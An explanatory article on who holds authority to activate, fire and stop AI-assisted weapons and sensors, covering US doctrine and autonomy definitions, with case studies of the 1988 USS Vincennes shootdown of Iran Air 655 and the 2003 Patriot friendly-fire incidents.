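# Who holds authority to activate or restrict AI in weapons and sensing systems

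## Who decides, who fires and who can stop a weapon

Armed forces divide control over a weapon into separate powers and give them to different people. For example, a minister approves a missile system, a general sends it to a region, a captain orders the crew to switch it on, and a sergeant fires it. These people form a chain of command, the line of persons through whom lawful military authority passes. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this arrangement because software can now carry out steps that a person of known rank used to perform.

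Activation authority is the right to switch a weapon or sensor into a mode in which it can act. Engagement authority is the right to order or approve the use of force against a target. Stop authority is the right to pause, abort or switch off an active system. One officer may hold all three, but often does not. An order that gives a crew activation authority does not by itself allow them to fire.

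### The acts and the people who hold them

The table breaks control down further. Practice differs between countries and services, so the last column gives the usual holder and not a rule.

| Act | What it settles | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a design | Whether the forces may develop and buy this kind of weapon | Political leaders and senior defence officials, with advice from lawyers and testers |
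| Deploying | Which force gets the weapon, and where it goes | Political leader for sending forces abroad; senior commander for the location |
| Activating | When the weapon enters a mode in which it can act | Unit commander, through the operator |
| Setting limits | The area, the hours, the kinds of target and the conditions for firing | Senior commander; the unit commander may narrow the limits |
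| Choosing a target | Which particular object to attack | Whoever holds engagement authority |
| Firing | The release of the weapon | Operator, the person who works it directly |
| Stopping | Whether an attack or a whole system halts | Operator, unit commander and their superiors |
| Changing the software | What the system recognises and how it responds | Manufacturer writes the change, officials approve it, maintainer installs it |

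Even with a cheap drone, different people can decide on a strike and carry it out. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike takes three to six people per drone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An engineer prepares the explosive, an operator watches the sensor and jamming feeds, a commander decides whether to attack, and a pilot steers the drone into the target.

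Having a weapon also does not mean having permission to use it. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed the approval of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports the department's statement that the memo does not change the rules on operational use. A base could therefore receive a jammer or an interceptor sooner without its commander gaining any new authority to use it against a drone. Under the memo, delivery counts as success only if operators also have the people, policies, permissions and training to use the system lawfully.

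A new version of a program that labels aircraft can change which ones a crew shoots at, even if no one's orders change. Software changes, the last row of the table, are easy to overlook because they look like maintenance. The Pentagon has begun to regulate one kind, changes that use AI-generated code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats such code as unverified. A human must review and approve any of it that would change a safety-critical function, and the developers stay accountable for it.

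### How authority passes down

Delegation means giving a subordinate a defined authority, with limits. Air defence is the clearest example, because the time between detecting a missile and having to fire at it may be too short to call headquarters.

The U.S. Army's air-defence manual (2020) separates command of a unit from control of its fire. Army officers command the missile batteries, but a different officer, the area air defense commander, controls their fire and sets the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. This is usually the officer who commands the joint force's aircraft, because the missiles share airspace with friendly planes. A battery commander can have the duty to defend an airfield without being free to decide when to shoot. To connect the two lines of authority, the Army places a round-the-clock fire control team with the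 commander who holds engagement authority.

When an air battle intensifies, commanders may delegate that authority as far down as the leader of an Avenger team, the small crew of a vehicle that carries short-range missiles. Under the Army's doctrine, a commander who delegates the decision remains responsible for what the subordinate does. The subordinate is also responsible, and in many legal systems must refuse an order that is obviously criminal.

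The decision to shoot down an aircraft can be split into separate authorities. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory that explains doctrine, lists identification, commit and engagement authorities. Identification authority is the power to label a radar track as friendly, hostile or unknown. Commit authority lets an officer send a fighter towards the track or have a battery prepare to engage it, but neither of these authorities includes permission to fire.

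To loosen or tighten that permission for many crews at once, commanders set a weapons control status:

- Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything in the air that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Under "weapons tight", crews may fire only at what they have positively identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

Weapons free and weapons tight differ in how they treat unknown aircraft. If a friendly jet's transponder fails, the air-defence computer may label the jet "unknown". Under weapons free, the crew may shoot it down. Under weapons tight, they may do so only if a person or system reclassifies it as "hostile". A commander's choice between the two orders can therefore determine whether the same sensor fault is fatal.

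Self-defence is the one exception to weapons hold, the strictest weapon control status. The U.S. Air Force explains that the right of self-defence is inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, although it may not extend to defending others; special instructions normally settle that point. A crew under weapons hold who believe a missile is coming at them may therefore fire without asking. If their belief rests on a computer's label, a wrong label can lead them to fire when weapons hold would otherwise forbid it.

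Commanders also issue fire control orders about particular targets. "Cease fire" means that a crew launches nothing more at a target but keeps tracking it, and missiles already in flight may continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order to stop firing and, if possible, destroy the missiles in flight. Because stop orders differ in this way, it is worth asking of any system whether a stop order applies only to further launches or also to weapons already in flight.

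### Approval and veto

A superior can control a subordinate's fire by requiring approval before each shot, or by letting the subordinate fire unless the superior vetoes it. Either way, a human can prevent any given attack. But if the superior doesn't respond because he is busy, asleep or dead, or because his communications are jammed, the shot goes ahead under the veto arrangement and not under the approval one.

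An operator can likewise hold either approval or veto power over a machine. Writers on military AI usually call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". The Altius, a drone from the US arms maker Anduril, has been described both ways. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts that Anduril marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call to engage or abort. Because the same drone can support either arrangement, its technical specifications are not enough to determine who decides.

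In an invented example, twenty drones approach a base within a minute. Eighteen are hostile and two are friendly drones returning to base, but the software has labelled all twenty hostile. The operator has time to examine eight, picks them at random and judges each correctly. If the system needs approval to fire, it does not fire at the twelve unexamined drones, so on average 18 × 12/20 = 10.8 hostile drones get through, and no friendly drones are lost. If the operator has only a veto, the system fires at all eighteen hostile drones and, on average, 2 × 12/20 = 1.2 friendly ones.

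Requiring approval can let attacks through, while relying on a veto can lead the weapon to hit the wrong thing. Which failure is worse depends on what the drones carry and who might be underneath or aboard. The example shows that a veto gives the operator little control once there are more targets than a person can check. In the extreme case, when the radio link is lost, the operator can't veto anything, while a weapon that needs approval can't fire.

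An unanswered request can also go to a higher office. ExecutiveGov reports that under Hegseth's counter-drone memo, a unit that has waited 30 days for an approver's answer must notify the secretary's front office. This process works for equipment paperwork but doesn't help a crew that has thirty seconds to act.

### Where AI enters

AI can enter this chain at three points. At the sensor, software turns radar returns or video into a label such as "tank" or "hostile aircraft". Further along, a decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but does not fire. At the end, the weapon itself may select and engage targets. A single operation may use all three, and a person who keeps the final decision may be working from a label and a ranking that software produced.

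US projects already span much of this range. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) lists automatic target identification, surveillance processing and tactical decision aids among their uses. Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so the results are weak evidence about the rest. Monitoring still matters for stop authority, because an officer with the right to switch off a faulty classifier needs a way to learn that it is faulty.

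The standard definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons come from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. This includes weapons whose operator has a veto, which the directive classes as operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify potential targets, prioritize selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator chooses what to attack.

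### How activation becomes the decision to fire

Suppose a major wants to destroy an enemy radar. She orders the launch of a remotely piloted drone at 14:00. At 14:40 the operator, a sergeant, sees a radar on his screen, but it is in the courtyard of a hospital, so he does not fire.

In a second version of this scenario, an autonomous loitering munition replaces the drone. This weapon circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives on it. One example, the Israeli Harpy, dates from the early 1990s. It detects and attacks radar emitters and, as Just Security notes, was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. At 14:00 the major limits the munition to a ten-kilometre square, two hours and one type of radar, then orders activation. At 14:40 it detects a matching signal from a radar in the same courtyard and dives.

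In the second version, the major made the last human decision instead of the sergeant, and she made it forty minutes earlier. She judged a class of objects in an area, based on what she knew at 14:00, whereas the sergeant would have judged a particular radar in a particular place. Activation authority now includes engagement authority, so the limits she set have to replace the sergeant's visual check. Stop authority remains separate, but someone can exercise it only if the munition has a radio link and they are watching.

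This changes where an investigator has to look for the decision and how much the person who made it could have known. It does not make the autonomous weapon unlawful or necessarily worse. The sergeant might have missed the hospital, and the major might have chosen an empty stretch of desert.

### Why the boundary is disputed

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline fell in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week. The order revived an old argument over how to distinguish semi-autonomous systems from autonomous ones.

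The wording of the 2023 directive is part of the problem. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon can do, and a semi-autonomous one by what it "is intended to" do. A drone that can select its own targets, but that a military intends to use only with an operator's approval, seems to fit both definitions. The directive resolves this by classifying weapons according to the modes in which the military intends to use them. That is workable inside a ministry, but outsiders cannot classify a weapon by examining it. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is a well-known example. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya that it had attacked autonomously there. Its manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

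The phrase "specific target group" causes a different difficulty. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes before, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then attacks the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that the commander selected. The drones would have to work out which tanks in the area belonged to the original formation, and that looks very much like selecting targets. The article recommends a tighter definition rather than a new framework.

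CSIS would go further. It argues that the decisive choice lies in the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once. It therefore proposes to count any agent as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent sits in a munition or in the program that commands one. This is reasonable, because a drone that only flies where a program sends it has not selected a target. But CSIS also says the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is a much wider category. A program that only ranks targets for an officer to approve fits that category but not the proposed definition. The Pentagon's rules for weapon autonomy would apply to such a program only if it counts as a weapon.

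## USS Vincennes, 1988: the captain's firing authority

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Aegis tracked the airliner accurately, and the captain decided to fire. The case is therefore a test of how much a human decision protects against error when the people advising the decision-maker have the facts wrong.

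Most of the evidence comes from the official inquiry. Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, reconstructed the flight almost second by second from the ship's data tapes. His superiors General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, attached endorsements. All three cleared the captain, Will Rogers, but disagreed about how much his crew's mistakes mattered. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior officers did at their own consoles, so no one can establish which data they looked at.

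### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking each other's shipping, and US warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and a frigate, the Montgomery, closed on the boats and, with permission from their superiors, opened fire at 10:13 local time. At 10:17 Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military aircraft. It was 27 minutes late and bound for Dubai, on a route that led towards the two ships.

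The Vincennes's radar picked up the aircraft at 47 nautical miles. A console operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" because a task force order required that label for every track from Iran. At about 10:20, the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft had sent a transponder code, Mode II 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Another crew member then tagged it "F-14" on the large screens.

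A minute later Rogers's air-warfare adviser radioed the task force commander, Rear Admiral A. A. Less, to report an approaching F-14 and say that the Vincennes intended to engage it at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The crew had already begun warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, and the pilots did not answer. Around the same time an officer in the control room jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

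At 20 miles the adviser asked to fire. Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions to confirm that the aircraft was a fighter. At about 10:23:45, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the senior officers, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Within the next 20 to 30 seconds, Rogers decided to fire.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported or recalled by crew members |
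|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode III 6760, used throughout the flight | Mode II 1100, which suggested an F-14 |
| Altitude | Climbing, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending; several recalled about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | About 445 to 450 knots |
| Course | Inside a civilian air corridor, 3.4 miles off its centre line | Veering towards the Montgomery, into an attack position |

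The false figures also went up the chain of command. The Vincennes's report of the action gave the airliner's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending, but the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the water. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the inquiry's findings with Crowe's first public account, in which he described an aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

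### What Rogers could order and who had to act

Rogers already had the authority to fire. The rules of engagement normally required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before firing at it, except when the aircraft showed hostile intent. A captain could declare a force hostile on his own if he had no time to consult his superiors. Rogers had time, so Less had a chance to veto the shot. But Less had no usable live data link and could not check what the Vincennes told him, so he agreed based on the same false report.

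Standing orders gave weapons release authority aboard the ship only to the captain and the tactical action officer, who directed combat on his behalf. The air-warfare adviser could recommend firing but not order it.

The launch still needed several people to act. Fogarty's timeline of key turns and button presses shows the sequence:

- At 10:24:05 Rogers turned the firing key.
- Three seconds later the anti-air coordinator selected the Standard missile. He had already pressed "engage" four times without first choosing a weapon, and each time the system had asked him to choose one.
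- The missile supervisor assigned an illuminator, the radar that lights up the target so that the missile can home on it. He had requested one more than twenty times before that, but the system refused until others had completed their steps.
- He asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud, and at 10:24:19 pressed "firing authorize".
- The first missile left at 10:24:22 and hit 21 seconds later.

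This sequence made an accidental launch unlikely but did little to prevent a mistaken one, because the people pressing the buttons were following an order and shared the captain's beliefs about the aircraft. The coordinator later recalled that the aircraft was at 6,000 to 7,000 feet when the ship fired on it. Group approval can fail in the same way when everyone relies on the same false information.

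### Aegis modes and doctrine statements

Rogers's crew launched by hand, but Aegis can also operate with much less human action. People order each step of an engagement in manual mode, while in fully automatic mode the system fires at any tracked object that meets preset conditions unless someone stops it. Published accounts differ on the names and number of modes, but the intermediate ones automate part of the sequence and leave the launch to a person. The Army's Patriot missile system also has an automatic mode.

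The stored conditions are called doctrine statements. Each one makes the system take a set action when a track meets certain limits, and many trigger actions short of firing. On 3 July one statement made the system query the transponders of tracks around the ship every minute. Another labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if, among other conditions, it was flying at 55,000 feet or higher and between 1,150 and 2,200 knots. Flight 655 was far outside those limits, but an operator following a written order gave it the same kind of label.

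Other statements were meant to alert the crew to inbound aircraft at 45 to 55 miles and again at 15 to 30 miles. The airliner was first detected at 47 miles and was heading for the ship, so it seems it should have triggered both alerts. Yet Fogarty reported that no target set off an alert during the engagement, and he did not explain why. The published list of statements is incomplete because censors blacked out its first entry.

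One weapon on the Vincennes was in an automatic mode that morning, a close-in gun that served as a last defence against missiles. The crew had activated it but kept "hold fire" on, which blocked it from shooting. The ship's only other close-in gun had broken down.

Writing or approving a doctrine statement that allows a launch means making the firing decision in advance, so the power to do so is a form of engagement authority. Under the Vincennes's standing orders, Rogers or the tactical action officer would presumably have had to give that approval. Specialists can draft and enter such a rule without holding that authority. The power to cancel a rule is a form of stop authority, and for safety more people should be able to cancel one than to activate it. Fogarty listed the statements in force but did not record who had written or activated each one, or who could cancel it.

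The task force, above Rogers in the chain of command, had ordered that all tracks from Iran be labeled "assumed enemy". This worked much like a doctrine statement, except that people carried it out. After the shootdown, Crist said he would have the order corrected.

### The captain of the Sides

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that the aircraft was not a threat, based on how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. He was right that it was harmless, but since he considered the F-14's abilities, he does not seem to have recognised it as an airliner. Two of his crew identified it more accurately, as one of the regular flights that sailors called "Haj" flights. They said they had told the Sides's tactical action officer, who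 did not recall hearing it.

None of this affected the launch. The Vincennes had just taken tactical control of the Sides, so Rogers was directing the Sides's captain, who had no authority to order or stop the firing of the Vincennes's missiles. Rogers had no duty to ask for his view. Fogarty's account includes no message from the Sides's captain to Rogers objecting to the shot. After making his judgment, the Sides's captain turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane to the west.

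The judgment of the Sides's captain would not have settled the matter, because one of his reasons concerned the danger to his own ship rather than the Vincennes. His altitude reading would have been more useful, because it contradicted the report that the plane was descending, and asking for it by radio would have taken a few seconds. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" did reach Rogers, but he too could only offer an opinion. A right to dissent matters little in a case like this unless someone must answer the objection before firing.

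The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer without authority over the missiles, may have influenced the decision more than either of them. He testified that he used every gap on the command circuit to keep the senior officers informed about the approaching aircraft, and he was reportedly yelling towards the end.

### Whether the misreading decided the outcome

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the first leaks from the inquiry blamed the crew and cleared the equipment. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's data. This supports the usual lesson of the case, that a human decision to fire is not a safeguard by itself.

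An automatic system would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Aegis could measure an aircraft's altitude and speed but could not identify its type, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The result would have depended on the stored rule. If the rule was to fire at any "assumed enemy" that came within 20 miles without answering, the system would have destroyed Flight 655 about a minute and a half earlier than Rogers did. A system set to fire only at descending aircraft would not have fired on the airliner, or on a real attacker that stayed high.

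Crowe doubted that the crew's errors changed anything. He argued that without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also argued that the aircraft was low enough to attack even while climbing. But Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

Rogers's own conduct doesn't settle this disagreement. He had heard that the aircraft was an F-14 and still held fire at 20 miles, so that label was not enough to make him shoot at that range. Between then and the launch, he heard that it was descending, and it came within about ten miles, where his missiles became less likely to hit. Either the report of descent or the shorter range could have led him to fire.

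If Crowe was right, accurate reports would not have saved the passengers, and the more important fault was presuming that an unidentified aircraft from Iran was hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes him as saying that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft "had not come to participate" in the battle. By that reasoning, the airliner had to be proved harmless, mainly by its pilots answering the radio.

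An aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings was a poor test of whether it was hostile. The task force itself had briefed newly arrived ships that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with take-off and climb to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

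### Stress, displays and the captain's conduct

Fogarty gave most weight to stress. The crew had never been in combat before. When one of the ship's two main guns jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the control room. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort information to fit it. This would explain why the coordinator reported a descent while his own console showed a climb. However, the experts arrived after the hearing had closed, and Fogarty also considered simpler errors, such as that the coordinator might have mixed up range and altitude, or called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes.

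Display design probably explains the false F-14 code better than stress does. The device that showed transponder replies picked them up at a range the operator set by hand, and this setting did not follow the selected aircraft. The identification supervisor left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the code, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal unusually far. The large screens also could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty recommended changing both. The poor design made mistakes easier to make, but the correct altitude did appear on the smaller console in front of the air-warfare adviser, who could have checked it at a glance.

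A reused track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then adopted the Sides's number for it, 4131. Minutes later a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that crew members wrongly remembered for Flight 655. The similar speeds suggest that the reused number contributed to the error, but they don't prove it. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared a number at the same time, and ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link.

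Some analysts instead blamed Captain Rogers's aggressiveness, and Iran's government holds that US forces provoked the Iranians and then fired recklessly, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iran Air Flight 655*. Fogarty's findings partly support this view. Rogers closed on the gunboats at high speed, and his ship entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. The rules allowed entry only in limited circumstances, such as pursuing an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. But two of the boats had turned towards the US ships, and Rogers waited longer to fire at the aircraft than his adviser wanted.

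The way Rogers organised his crew is stronger evidence against him. He moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, which left an inexperienced officer as anti-air coordinator. Rogers relied on the adviser's word and did not usually read his own console. The adviser also had to handle the task force radio, which made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently. Crist concluded that the change removed a double check, though he thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this.

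These official judgments were not fully independent, because Fogarty was on Crist's staff and Crist's command was responsible for the ships in the Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Probe Not Over, Reagan Says* reported that some members of a congressional armed services committee were sceptical of leaked findings that seemed to clear both Rogers and Aegis. This is a reason for caution about the verdict on Rogers, but much less so about the altitude and speed data, because the Sides's readings and separate intelligence matched the Vincennes's tapes on the two main points, the climb and the civilian transponder code.

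In the end the Navy punished no one. Crist had issued an administrative censure, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation, as the official copy of Fogarty's report shows. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci instead announced changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for their operators.

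## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: when an order to get ready became an order to fire

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station for its crew, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three men aboard. The Patriot crews believed an error that their computers had produced, whereas the Vincennes crew got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the ship's computers had it right.

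### Automatic mode

A Patriot crew must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode but can only veto shots in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He explains that Patriot operates in lower and more cluttered airspace than Safeguard did, so it is more likely to misidentify what it tracks. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

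Crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, because such engagements are too fast and complicated for people to direct step by step. Hawley writes that apparent success then led the Army to trust the mode too much. The mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, because once it was on, operators had few chances to influence an engagement.

In 2003 the Patriots' job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Over 30 days, they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

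Because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, even rare errors made up a large share of engagements. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those two shootdowns were 18 percent of the Patriots' eleven engagements. In his book *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre gives the share as 25 percent, which Army investigators called unacceptable. His count includes an incident in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

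### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. when the missile hit it. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. A US-led operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, but the rules of engagement gave a battery's own crew the authority to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. Scharre writes that the decision fell to a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

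The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software had classified the Tornado as one because its descent matched very broad criteria, which were based on the many types of such missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The crew then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning.

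A second, unencrypted IFF code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might have made it harder to get the codes. The lack of equipment also left the crew without the wider picture of the airspace that would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado.

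The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed the rules of engagement. A presentation on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) reports a belief that the shootdowns happened in automatic mode, but the Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile. If that is right, a human approved the shot but had almost nothing to judge it by except the software's label.

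### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. The batteries stayed in automatic mode. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to their aircraft carrier from a mission over central Iraq. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that one Patriot battery mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile. The battery told the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each crew's report made the others more confident that the jet was a missile.

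This agreement between radars was poor evidence that a missile was real. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile trajectory, or "ghost track". Battery crews could talk to their battalion but lacked dependable ways to compare tracks with other systems, such as airborne radar. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

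*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the fullest description of what the crew saw. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had accompanied the battalion early in the war but relied on unnamed Army sources for the shootdown. They told him that the battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that several batteries were tracking, launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery itself. The soldiers were used to false tracks, but this one looked unlike any they had seen. The command centre's screen also showed a second target, which the radar labelled unknown.

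The soldiers could have pressed one tab to check whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone had looked at the data. Riggs's sources said only seconds remained before the predicted impact, but gave no exact figure. Riggs also reported that the Patriots were under "weapons free", which he took to mean that a battalion could launch without higher approval.

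The battery fired two PAC-3 missiles, which switch on their own seekers as they near a target. According to Hawley, there was no ballistic missile, and the seekers found White's jet instead. Scharre adds that the jet was transmitting its IFF signal and that the Patriot radar showed it as an aircraft. Central Command found that operators mistook the jet itself for a missile, which is hard to reconcile with these accounts.

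### From "ready" to launch

According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

The evidence for this mechanism is stronger than the evidence for what the tactical director intended. Thirteen years before Hawley's account, Riggs's sources described an order to bring the launchers "up to operate", which set off an automated launch. Scharre gives the same account and adds that the battery was in manual mode for anti-radiation missiles. However, Scharre interviewed Hawley and wrote the preface to his report, so their accounts are not fully independent.

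The official summary is less clear about whether the command centre told the battery to get ready or to fire. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news report, quotes the summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". It also quotes the investigators' finding that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status, without saying how. But the summary also says the centre's staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor, and The Washington Post reported that the centre ordered the launch. The tactical director may therefore have meant the battery to fire. There are no recordings to check because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

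Whatever he meant, the order concerned the status of the launchers, and in automatic mode a launch needed only three conditions:

- The battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.
- The software had classified a track as a ballistic missile to engage.
- At least one launcher was ready.

The first two conditions were already met when the tactical director gave his order, and the order met the third. If the screen had been empty, the same order would only have activated the launchers. The authority to activate the launchers therefore included the authority to fire them whenever the software showed a missile, which was also when an officer was most likely to want them ready.

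Standby gave commanders time to reconsider, but it did not add a separate step for approving the target. Switching the battery to semi-automatic before readying the launchers would have separated the decision to get ready from the decision to fire, although it might have been too slow against a real missile. Aegis ships have a similar safeguard, a key that blocks every launch, but the crew Scharre watched on a simulator knew that turning the key in automatic mode would cause the system to fire.

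Once the missiles had launched, the only authority left was to abort them in flight, which a Patriot operator can do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not done so. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. Navy officials told White's father that his son saw the launch and tried to evade the missiles, but that they destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

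### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to engage targets, even in self-defence. The Air Force had to authorise each shot, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. He describes automatic mode as still part of the system but does not say who may put a battery in it.

The Army added more oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching trainees how to question the system's classifications. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to the training, but did not make the courses much longer. *Machine Failing* also reports software upgrades and changes to the operators' displays. These steps were in line with the Defense Science Board's recommendation to give operators more control. The board also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and a fix for the encrypted IFF system, which was known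 from exercises to perform poorly. The British Ministry of Defence said it was introducing an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

Even after these changes, Hawley reported, similar errors still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. It is less clear whether a Patriot was responsible for a more recent incident. US Central Command announced in March 2026 that three US F-15s had been involved in a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait and that the pilots were safe. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. An investigation was pending when the article appeared.

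### Why supervision takes more expertise

Hawley argues that a crew needs more skill when the machine does most of the work. An operator who fires by hand practises the task constantly, whereas a supervisor mostly watches and must step in when something unusual happens. An Army general described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". To step in well, the supervisor has to understand how the software reaches its classifications and when they are likely to be wrong.

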